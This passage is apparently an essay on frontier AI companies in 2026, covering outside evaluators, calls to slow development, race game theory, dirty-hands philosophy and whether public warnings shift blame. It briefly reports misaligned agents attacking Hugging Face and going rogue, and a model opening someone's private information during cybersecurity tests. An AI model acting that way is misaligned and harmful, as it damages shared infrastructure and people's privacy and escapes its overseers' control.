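Anthropic and OpenAI have also given outside evaluators access. In October, Anthropic gave access much like an employee's to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them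 to delay publication.

Evaluators reduce the risk only if their findings change what a company does. The media scholar Dave Karpf objects to the comparison with banking in his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. METR can embarrass Anthropic by publishing an alarming finding, but it can't fine the company. Still, leaders who invite evaluators in know that this makes it harder to claim ignorance later.

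Six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) accepted wider, voluntary commitments on 29 September by signing a White House document on AI safety practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

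The companies' policies allow them to lower their standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Anthropic overhauled its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026 and dropped a pledge not to train more powerful models unless it already had adequate safeguards.

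There is a reasonable argument for this flexibility when the danger is misuse. If a rival's model already helps terrorists design a weapon, a second company may add little risk by releasing a similar one. But when the danger is loss of control, each badly aligned model is another chance of disaster, so a rival's carelessness doesn't make a company's own any safer. And if every company has a clause like OpenAI's, one careless competitor could lead all of them to lower their standards. Each could then cite the others' standards in its defense, as the owners of the tugs without radios could.

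### The offers to slow down

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, including senior executives, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They left open whether development should slow yet. A week later the number of signatories had passed 1,300, according to Gottheimer (2026) in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*.

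Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's wording and that he had discussed "the need to pace it" with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly, starting now. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The attack on Hugging Face also worried him because a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could have done catastrophic damage. He urged every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it.

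He also explained why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones, so he couldn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. He compares learning from those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are far more informative. He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if researchers used the time to improve alignment.

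This is a more serious admission than his 25% estimate of things going really badly, because Amodei has said that a safer course exists and roughly how long it would take. A leader who only thinks AI is dangerous may still believe that nobody can do better than carry on. In the same essay, Amodei writes that building AI "too fast is reckless". A critic can argue that his company is at the front of an industry he thinks is moving recklessly fast. His defence has to be that Anthropic can't slow the industry by itself.

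His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other is doing.

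Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Franzen points out that this step didn't pause the company's model development or slow its training. It was still useful, because rivals have little reason to trust a slowdown that nobody can check.

Altman replied within hours. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, promising that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

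In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter he added that Amodei's concern had not been strong enough to delay the sale. A company that is ahead has a selfish reason to want everyone to slow down, since that could preserve its lead. That doesn't make the proposal bad, but it makes a slowdown by Anthropic alone more convincing than a request that everyone slow down together.

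### The antitrust waiver and Sacks's reply

Rival companies can break competition law by agreeing to restrict what they produce, so Amodei also asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let them discuss safety without the discussion itself creating a legal problem. Governments wouldn't have to take part. He had grounds for concern, as the Associated Press reported that same month that chatbot subscribers had sued four AI companies over their leaders' support for slowing down.

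Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that David Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI chief until March, wrote that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He accused them of pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also argued that product liability and market pressure already discipline them.

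Sacks is right that a company such as Anthropic needs no antitrust waiver to delay its next model on its own. But he blurs the difference between that and agreeing with a competitor to slow down, which is what Amodei was worried about. He is also wrong to rely on liability to prevent the worst outcomes. A company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to be careful, but nobody could sue if everyone were dead. In his November essay, Amodei argued for regulation in addition to liability.

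### Two kinds of race

Whether a leader needs his rivals' agreement before slowing down depends on what he would do if they slowed first. Axios described the companies as facing a prisoner's dilemma, in which he would race even if his rivals slowed. The table illustrates this with invented profits, in billions of dollars, for one of two equally matched companies. The other company faces the same payoffs.

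| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows** | 30 | 10 |
| **The company races** | 50 | 20 |

Racing raises a company's profits from 30 to 50 if its rival slows, and from 10 to 20 if its rival races. Both companies therefore race and earn 20 each, although they would have earned 30 each if both had slowed.

These figures leave out the risk of extinction. Suppose the company's leader puts that risk at 5% if both companies slow down and 25% if either races. If he counts extinction as a loss of $1,000 billion, he subtracts $50 billion from his result if both slow down and $250 billion otherwise.

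| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The company slows** | −20 | −240 |
| **The company races** | −200 | −230 |

If the rival slows, the leader now does far better by slowing too. If the rival races, the leader still does slightly better by racing, because slowing alone wouldn't lower the risk and would cost him $10 billion. This game is a stag hunt, which Carlsmith thinks AI development may resemble.

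A leader doesn't have to be unusually altruistic to be in this game. Counting human extinction as a loss of $1,000 billion values each of the world's 8 billion people at $125. With these profits and risks, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the leader counts extinction as worse than losing $100 billion, or $12.50 a person. The table omits the benefits of getting AI sooner, and a leader who thinks delay would cause many deaths by postponing cures would have to add them. Amodei expects enormous medical benefits and still wants the industry to slow down.

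A leader who believes the probabilities he states publicly may therefore be in the second game, even if his financial incentives suggest otherwise. Insisting that he is in a prisoner's dilemma weakens his defence, because in that game he would race even if every rival stopped.

How much the waiver would help also depends on which game the companies are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, permission to talk would do little, because each company would still profit by breaking its word. Only an enforceable agreement or a law would help. In a stag hunt, talking can help, because each company wants to slow down and needs only to be confident that the others will too. Evaluators help for the same reason. But in that case Sacks has a point, because one company could build that confidence by slowing down where the others can see it.

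### Going first

Suppose the leader in the second table expects his rival to race if he does, which leaves him with −230. If he publicly slows first, he gets −20 if the rival follows and −240 if it doesn't. With *f* as the probability that the rival follows, going first is better if

−20 × *f* − 240 × (1 − *f*) > −230

This is true whenever *f* is above about 4.5%. Going first is less attractive if a worse company would take the lead, as the replacement argument holds. If leaving the rival in front would raise the risk of extinction from 25% to 30%, −240 becomes −290, and *f* must be above about 22%. A leader could reasonably doubt that his rivals are that likely to follow, but he can't settle the matter just by saying that they might not.

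Amodei has given reasons to think that rivals might follow if Anthropic slowed down. He tells people who accept jobs at Anthropic to inform the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this kind of influence a "Race to the Top". OpenAI also matched his promise on evaluators within hours. Admitting evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this doesn't show that OpenAI would copy a long pause. Still, Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that rivals follow its example, so he can't easily assume that they would ignore a pause.

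He also concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field". If so, the leading company would take some pressure off the others by slowing down, even if none of them followed. Mowshowitz adds that racing for first is harder to justify because Amodei admits a company can set a good example from second place.

In November, writers on AI safety argued about whether a company should stop alone. According to *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander named the position he opposed SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". He defines its supporters as people who think safety-minded companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Alexander would prefer a worldwide pause but doubts that it will happen. His fallback is for the most safety-minded companies to stay ahead, pause together when AI is about to become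 truly dangerous, and use their lead to make it safe. He fears that they won't have that lead if they stop now.

Mowshowitz thinks that Alexander is right to prepare in case a worldwide pause fails, and that an extreme version of SURA could do harm. But he thinks the builders must show that they have a very good reason to keep making something that might kill everyone.

Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *Contra Scott on SURA* that the fallback is in practice the same as the cruder view that our side should win because we are the good guys. He would rather people follow rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. Racing now in order to pause later fails that test, since every company can think of itself as the careful one. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander said his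 first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies, though he accepted that those companies might fail to agree on a pause.

The fallback would also give safety researchers less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks they could use. He says the American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that used its entire lead to slow down would usually gain only a few months. Racing to widen the lead would also persuade rivals that the company had no intention of slowing down, which in a stag hunt gives them a reason to race.

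In *Three Points on AI Safety* (2026), the economics blogger Nicholas Decker defends racing on different grounds. He argues that companies need a lead and some market power to afford expensive precautions, and that if the leaders paused, trailing companies would catch up and all of them would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though he says his views are independent. His argument is a fair warning about long pauses, but it is awkward for Amodei to use, because Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everybody within at least the next three years, whereas Amodei worries about agents that could take over the internet within months.

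In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a more limited plan than either side's worst case. One company would stop capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if the others didn't follow. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with rivals.

This limits what a company loses if it wrongly expects its rivals to pause too. If it has a three-month lead and pauses alone for six weeks, it loses about half that lead. Irving also doubts that a promise to pause if rivals do would be easier for a company to make. To keep it, the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals were doing, which companies tend not to do.

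### What has slowed since September

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The delay would give Anthropic time to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, that Anthropic would extend it if necessary, and that six weeks was very substantial in such a close race. The delay moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

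After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable. The company calls this an experiment, and the wait could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei proposed that a law covering all frontier companies start with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could increase.

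Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was almost speechless at how short 14 days is. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the disaster by 84 days. On the same assumption, the longer waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The measures Anthropic has adopted on its own, including the six-week delay, add about four months.

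The gap is hard to defend by Amodei's own standards. Häggström still asks for too much when he says that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance of delay unconditionally, because a delay that only gives a more careless company the lead may not postpone the disaster. But Anthropic could have adopted the 60-day wait for one model, announced that it would return to 14 days if no rival followed, and seen how its rivals responded.

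Even so, the six-week delay is some evidence that Anthropic's leaders are trying to reduce the danger rather than only talking about it. The delay takes up a good part of a lead that may be only a few months long, and Anthropic chose it though no law required it.

New models have kept coming out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about two months after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), however, that its stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, which might have come even faster otherwise. Anthropic's delay can't have slowed any release yet, because it affects a model that the company doesn't plan to start pretraining until January.

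## Dirty hands and what is owed after choosing the lesser evil

If a leader is right that building powerful AI is the lesser evil, he has a justification, so he isn't reckless. But some philosophers think a person can wrong somebody even by making the best choice open to him, and that he then has to answer for that wrong. They call this the problem of dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

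### Walzer's guilty politician

The political theorist Michael Walzer gave the problem its modern form in *Political Action* (1973). He imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a long colonial war. When the politician arrives in the colony's capital to negotiate, terrorists have hidden bombs, set to go off within 24 hours, in apartment buildings around the city. Someone asks him to authorise the torture of a captured rebel leader who probably knows where the bombs are. He believes torture is always wrong, and said so angrily during his campaign, but he gives the order to save the people in the buildings.

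In Walzer's view, the politician ought to give the order, even though giving it makes him guilty of a moral crime. Sadness isn't enough, because he believes that he has wronged the prisoner. Saint Augustine wrote of a soldier who grieved over killing in a just war, but Augustine didn't consider such killing wrong. Walzer wants the politician to admit his guilt and bear it. He writes that a man who was only a politician would pretend that his hands were clean.

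Walzer adds that the politician must bear "a determinate penalty", after which his hands will be as clean as human hands can be. For example, Basil, a fourth-century bishop, suggested that soldiers who had killed in war should stay away from communion for three years. That penalty had a fixed length, and the soldier didn't choose it. Walzer concedes that there is usually nobody to impose a similar penalty on a politician.

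*Dirty Hands Defended* (Eggert, 2023) describes how Wolfgang Daschner, the deputy police chief of Frankfurt, ordered officers in 2002 to threaten a kidnapper with torture because he wouldn't say where an 11-year-old boy was. The boy was already dead. A German court convicted Daschner but gave him only a warning and a suspended fine, so he received a light punishment set by someone other than himself.

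### What a justified choice leaves behind

Bernard Williams argued that when two duties conflict, the weaker one remains even when the stronger one takes priority. Suppose you promise to drive a friend to a hospital appointment, but stop to help at a road accident and arrive an hour late. You were right to stop, but you still owe your friend an explanation, and perhaps the cost of a taxi. Philosophers call this leftover debt a moral remainder. Robert Nozick, whom Walzer cites, suggested that someone who breaks a moral rule for a good reason may have a "duty to make reparations".

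Fives (2024) objects that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on an outweighed reason. One answer is that the outweighed reason may be someone else's claim. If you turn down a well-paid job for a more interesting one, you give up only your own money, but if you break a promise to a friend, she loses something you had promised her. Eggert makes a similar point about a person who steers a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. Saving the five justifies steering the trolley, but it does not cancel the one person's right not to be killed.

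Williams also described a feeling he called agent-regret. In his example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people may rightly tell him he isn't to blame, but it would be strange if he felt no worse than a passer-by. Voyiakis quotes Williams's explanation that there is "something special about his relation to the happening" which his innocence can't remove. As Sussman (2014) puts the view, the driver should be moved to apologise and offer compensation, much as a guilty person would.

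An AI leader whose model killed people would differ from the lorry driver, who had no warning that the child would dart out, because the leader had been telling people for years that this might happen. The philosopher Stephen de Wijze proposes "tragic-remorse" for someone who knowingly violates a serious moral rule, because he thinks agent-regret is too weak and ordinary remorse would wrongly imply that the person had no justification. According to Nick and de Wijze (2023), in *50 Years of Dirty Hands*, a person who feels tragic-remorse is moved to justify his actions to those concerned and to repair the harm as far as he can.

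### Whether a justified act can also be wrong

The philosopher Kai Nielsen rejected this idea in *There is No Dilemma of Dirty Hands* (2007), a chapter arguing that a person facing two evils should always choose the lesser and does no wrong by choosing it. C. A. J. Coady's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Nielsen calling Walzer's idea "a conceptual confusion with unfortunate moral residues". Nielsen accepted that the politician would feel guilty, but insisted that feeling guilty is different from being guilty. Utilitarians reach the same conclusion more directly, because they think the right act is the one with the best results. If torturing the prisoner had the best results, it was simply right.

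On this view, an AI leader who correctly judged that building AI was the lesser evil would need no forgiveness. If he still felt guilty, his friends should try to console him.

Some utilitarians treat moral rules as summaries of what has usually worked. Walzer replies that people who break such rules tend to offer excuses as well as justifications, and offering an excuse means admitting a fault. Other utilitarians say that guilt is useful because it makes people slow to break good rules. Walzer doubts that a politician would keep feeling guilty if he came to believe that he was innocent and that his guilt was merely useful.

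Walzer gives the example of a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he fired a fatal shot. If a soldier thinks the execution is right, the trick spares him needless distress. But another soldier might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part for some overriding reason. Walzer argues that if the trick comforts him too, he can't have seriously believed the prisoner was innocent. The heads of rival AI companies are in a similar position, because none of them knows whose model might cause a catastrophe. A leader who tells himself that it will probably be somebody else's is taking the same kind of comfort as that second soldier.

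People's feelings and habits of speech can be mistaken, so they do not prove that the guilt is real. Debts are better evidence that some moral burden remains after the right choice. Climbers who break into a cabin to survive a storm choose rightly, but nearly everyone thinks they should pay for the door. Nielsen could agree that they should pay and still deny that they are guilty. The two sides could therefore agree on much of what a leader should do afterwards while disagreeing about whether to call him a wrongdoer.

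### A chief executive in the politician's place

Walzer's description fits the politician because of four facts about him:

- Every alternative to what he does is worse.
- He wrongs a particular person.
- He has authority to act for other people.
- He is ready to answer for what he did.

Walzer later made the test of necessity much stricter. In his writing on war, as Coady explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed leaders to kill innocent people deliberately only when a whole community faced destruction. He thought the British bombing of German cities passed this test early in the Second World War, when a Nazi victory seemed likely, but not later. Human extinction is a grave enough danger, but an AI company could easily carry on after the necessity had ended, as the British bombing did.

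The tortured prisoner is one man, but an AI leader endangers everyone, so it is harder to say whom the leader wrongs. That need not weaken anyone's complaint, because each person he endangers is a particular person. The reason building is the lesser evil matters more. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% without his company, all of it from rivals' models. With his company, the risk is 19%, of which 13% comes from rivals' models and 6% from his own. Everyone is slightly safer, but they now face a 6% chance of being killed by his model.

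*Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* concerns choices like this one, in which a person does a lesser evil to stop someone else from doing a greater one. Such choices would never arise if everyone were conscientious. The people this leader endangers have only a weak complaint against him. If a man pushes a stranger out of the path of a lorry and breaks her wrist, he should apologise and help her up, but he has hardly committed a moral crime.

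The complaint is stronger if his company raises the risk from 20% to 21% and only the cures it will bring justify the increase. He is putting some people in more danger so that others can live longer. If they had a right to refuse, he has overridden it, even though his reasons are good.

AI companies have also wronged people in more ordinary ways. Anthropic owes at least an explanation to the person whose private information its model opened during cybersecurity tests, however valuable those tests were.

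The chief executive's position is weakest on authority, because the public didn't elect him. Walzer contrasts entrepreneurs with politicians, who claim to act "on our behalf, even in our name". Some philosophers infer that voters share the guilt, and Martin Hollis wrote of politicians that "When their hands get dirty, so do ours." Coady doubts this, since hiring a debt collector doesn't authorise him to torture people. The chief executive can still have dirty hands, because Walzer allows that people get them in private life too. But he can't pass part of the blame to the public by saying he acted for them. His directors, investors and senior staff are better candidates to share it, because they chose to take part.

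The founder also profits from his choice. Eggert says people don't perform dirty-handed acts for personal gain, but the category can't exclude everyone who gains from such an act. Walzer observes that even a good politician can't serve the public without serving himself, because success brings him power and glory. A founder whose shares become more valuable may likewise be sincere. But outsiders have reason to doubt his judgement that he had no better option, and he can't remove that doubt by assuring them of his motives.

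Being ready to answer for a choice takes more than feeling anguish about it. Walzer distrusts the leader he calls a "suffering servant", who lies or sends other people to their deaths and tells everyone how much he suffers for it, because "he himself fixes the price he pays". A chief executive who tells an interviewer how much the danger troubles him hasn't given anybody the power to judge him.

Some philosophers think nobody should punish people with dirty hands. Nick and de Wijze report Neil Levy's argument that these people aren't blameworthy, because they had no genuine chance to act morally, and Tamar Meisels's argument that it is wrong to punish someone for doing what we wanted. Both arguments apply less well to a chief executive than to a politician. Levy's is weaker for a founder, who sought out the position that forced the choice on him, and Meisels's is weaker because most Americans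 in Quinnipiac's September poll wanted AI companies to slow down or stop.

### Oppenheimer's sin and Anthropic's apology

In a lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in November 1947, Robert Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin", and that they could not lose this knowledge. But in Tokyo in 1960, he said that he didn't regret his part in the technical success of the atomic bomb. Someone with dirty hands can consistently believe both that he had to do the work and that it was a sin.

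The sentence is a vague acknowledgement, though. Oppenheimer said it was true only "in some sort of crude sense", and he attributed the sin to physicists in general, without mentioning himself or the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. According to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, John von Neumann said that some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin. The joke was unfair to Oppenheimer, who had done something more useful than confess when he helped to draft a 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The plan would have limited the power he and his colleagues had created.

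The nearest equivalent from an AI company is a passage in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character and values the company wants its model Claude to have. Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently, with more caution and less commercial pressure. It describes its strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. The company blames competition, limited time and immature science for some of its shortcomings, but adds, "We take full responsibility for our actions regardless."

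The passage is close to what Walzer asks for. Anthropic says it is doing what it thinks best in bad circumstances and declines to use them as an excuse. But in the first sentence it criticises civilisation rather than itself, and the passage doesn't explain what taking full responsibility would involve.

The apology that follows is narrower than the admission. Anthropic writes that if Claude is a moral patient, meaning a being whose interests matter morally, and is bearing costs from the way Anthropic creates it, then "to whatever extent we are contributing unnecessarily to those costs, we apologize." This is addressed to Claude. The passage also mentions doing right by "the rest of the world", but the apology doesn't extend to people whom AI might kill.

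The word "unnecessarily" also limits Anthropic's apology to harm that the company could have avoided. That is an ordinary apology, whereas a person with dirty hands apologises for a wrong that he had to commit. If the race forces the company to treat its models worse than it would like, the apology doesn't cover that treatment.

An apology to the public would admittedly be out of place in this document. Amanda Askell, its main author, told Axios (*How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, 2026) that the company wrote it specifically for Claude. The law professor Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, argues that if Anthropic considers the document inaccessible to the public, it should have produced a version better suited to ordinary readers. Amodei's essays would be a more natural place to address the public. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote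 parts of the section containing the apology to Claude, had said two months earlier that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. If he is right, Anthropic owes an acknowledgement to the public as well as to Claude.

Anthropic at least attached some commitments to its apology. It promises to keep the weights of models it has released for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases, and to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. These steps may benefit nobody, but they use some of the company's resources, and outsiders can ask whether it has kept its word.

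### If the catastrophe never comes

The torture victim and the child under the lorry were both injured, whereas an AI leader may endanger billions of people for years without hurting any of them. A standard example in the debate that Thomas Nagel's *Moral luck* (1976) helped to start involves two drivers who forget to have their brakes checked. The brakes fail on both cars, but only one driver hits and kills a child. The drivers were equally careless. Only one has a grieving family to compensate, but the other can't conclude from his luck that he had no duty to check his brakes.

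The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty seemed to hold that a political leader who does something terrible for a good cause is guilty only if the cause fails. Walzer replies that success would relieve the leader but not make him innocent, because "history has no powers of absolution". His victims may forgive him when they see the good result, but that is for them to decide. By the same reasoning, fifty years of safe and useful AI would not show that its builders were entitled to take the risk.

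But a duty to compensate people for harm requires some harm. A leader who exposed people to a justified risk without hurting them doesn't owe them damages, just as a driver doesn't owe an apology to every pedestrian he passes. If they had a claim not to be exposed without a say, he owes them an explanation of how large he thought the risk was, what he expected them to gain, and why he didn't wait. He should also stop taking the risk as soon as it is no longer justified. If his company made everyone safer, the explanation may be all he owes.

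Compensation for a risk of extinction has to be paid in advance, because afterwards nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Suppose a company adds half a percentage point to the risk of extinction, and the benefits justify it. At the American value of $250,000 for a year of life, a person with 40 years left would lose $10 million by dying, so a 1-in-200 chance of death is worth $50,000. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost $400 trillion, more than three times what the world produces in a year. Using a lower value for life in poorer countries would reduce the total, but no company could pay even a tenth of $400 trillion.

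### Repair before any harm

Since money can't settle what a leader owes, he would have to meet most of that obligation by making people safer. He could fund defences that protect people who never use his products, such as stockpiles of masks and vaccines against engineered diseases, or free security repairs for hospitals and power grids. Testing his own models wouldn't count, because he needed to do that to make the risk acceptable. The defences would help against misuse, but would do much less against a superintelligence that had escaped human control. To address that danger, he could fund safety research and share it with his rivals.

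He could also give up his profit from the gamble. The pledge by Amodei and his co-founders to give away 80% of their wealth goes some way towards this. But a donor who chooses the causes and keeps a fortune still decides for himself how much he owes. A stricter leader might let an independent fund distribute everything he earned above an ordinary salary, with a share for the countries likely to get AI's benefits last.

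Accepting outside judgement comes closest to Walzer's penalty, because somebody else decides what the leader must do. The evaluators at Anthropic can publish criticism but can't stop a training run. Amodei has said that governments should be able to block dangerous releases, but a leader can give up some control before a law requires it. His company could sign a contract that lets an outside panel, whose members it doesn't appoint, halt its most dangerous work. This would be a far greater sacrifice for him than an apology, and it would protect people before any harm occurred.

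One danger is that a company would treat such payments as a fee for carrying on. Nick and de Wijze record the common objection that the idea of dirty hands gives bad people a convenient excuse. The political theorist Peter Digeser thinks that even forgiving politicians would make it too easy for them to present immoral acts as necessary, and he recommends suspicion instead. The same suspicion is reasonable towards a chief executive who announces both that he had no choice and that he is sorry.

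Coady argues in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that people who plead necessity must try to change the conditions that force them to do wrong, and that their plea "should ring hollow" if they don't. For an AI leader, this means trying to end the race. Amodei's campaign for a coordinated slowdown counts in his favour here. A leader who blamed the race while lobbying against every limit on it would have no such defence.

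## Whether a public warning passes responsibility to governments and the public

AI leaders have asked governments to regulate AI for years. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable models. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures was no longer enough, and that governments should regulate frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft.

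A leader who has publicly warned of catastrophe and asked to be regulated can say that he has done his part and that the rest is up to legislators and voters. This argument has some merit, because elected governments have a far better claim than a chief executive to decide what risks a country runs. If they hear the warning and let the work continue, he has something like their permission.

The claim that a public warning passes responsibility to governments and the public could mean three things. The warning might make the leader less to blame, it might make the people who ignore it more to blame, or it might do both, with some of the blame passing from the leader to them. Critics can accept that legislators who ignore a warning are at fault without excusing the leader, so the leader needs to show that the warning reduces his own blame.

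### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Suppose a plumber cracks a gas pipe in a block of flats, tells the landlord and leaves without shutting off the gas. In one case, the landlord ignores him and the building explodes. In another, the landlord calls the emergency line at once, but the engineers arrive too late to prevent the explosion. The landlord deserves a great deal of blame in the first case and none in the second. The plumber did the same thing in both cases, so he is equally to blame in both, and the total blame is greater when the landlord ignores him.

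Blame is not a fixed sum to be divided among the people responsible. If it were, the plumber would be less guilty just because the landlord he warned was lazy, and he could reduce his guilt further by warning all 100 tenants, provided they ignored him too. People may think of blame this way because compensation works like that. If the explosion cost £1 million, whatever the landlord pays reduces what the plumber owes.

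The plumber is still better than one who leaves without warning anyone, because he gave other people a chance to prevent the explosion. But the warning excuses him less if he could easily have shut off the gas himself.

Responsibility can pass from one person to another. If you tell a friend that your car has bad brakes and he borrows it anyway, he has accepted the risk for himself but not for pedestrians, so you may still be at fault if he hits one. An AI leader is in a worse position than you, because he is driving the car himself. A driver who shouts that his brakes are failing gives pedestrians a chance to get out of the way and the police a reason to stop him, but he should still pull over.

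### What a warning does in product law

In 1998 the Texas Supreme Court held a tyre manufacturer, Uniroyal Goodrich, liable for an injury even though it had warned of the danger. Roberto Martinez, a mechanic, had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a slightly larger rim. A label on the tyre warned people never to do this and showed a worker being thrown into the air. The tyre exploded and badly injured him. The court held the company liable because there was evidence that a safer design was available and would have prevented the explosion.

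The American Law Institute took the same position that year in its restatement of product liability law. If a maker can reasonably design a danger out of a product, it generally has to do so rather than leave a significant risk in place and warn people about it.

If a company could reasonably take the extra year or two that Amodei thinks would make AI much safer, warning the public is no substitute for taking it. To justify not taking it, a leader would have to argue that slowing down isn't reasonable while his rivals carry on.

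Warnings also help only people who can act on them. A label telling patients not to drive after taking a medicine is useful because they can leave the car at home. Bystanders rarely have such a choice. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), which involved an allegedly defective car that swerved into oncoming traffic, the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers because buyers can inspect a car and choose a reputable maker. Nearly everyone an AI catastrophe would kill is a bystander in this sense.

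The law on prescription drugs supports the leaders' case better. A drug company can usually meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, who understands the danger and can refuse to prescribe the drug. A leader could argue that governments are in the doctor's position because they, unlike members of the public, can stop a dangerous model.

But a drug company can lose this protection. Parke-Davis had warned doctors that its antibiotic Chloromycetin could cause a fatal blood disorder, but it also promoted the drug heavily. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a case brought after a patient died, the California Supreme Court held that heavy promotion can cancel out an adequate warning if it persuades doctors to disregard the warning. By analogy, an AI company has not really warned legislators about a danger if its lobbyists tell them not to act on it.

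### How Washington responded

President Trump heard the warnings of September 2026 and rejected them. He called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes his reason for refusing to slow down: "Whoever wins AI, wins." Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He evidently took this as a reason to doubt the warnings, though it could equally be a reason to believe them.

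In June, Trump's administration banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that the administration had to use export control law because no law dealt specifically with AI safety. The White House also asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, Trump raised the possibility of further controls, as Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI model going rogue* reported. By August he was complaining that Congress wanted to regulate the industry "out of business", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump Says Congress Wants to Regulate AI Industry ‘Out of Business’*.

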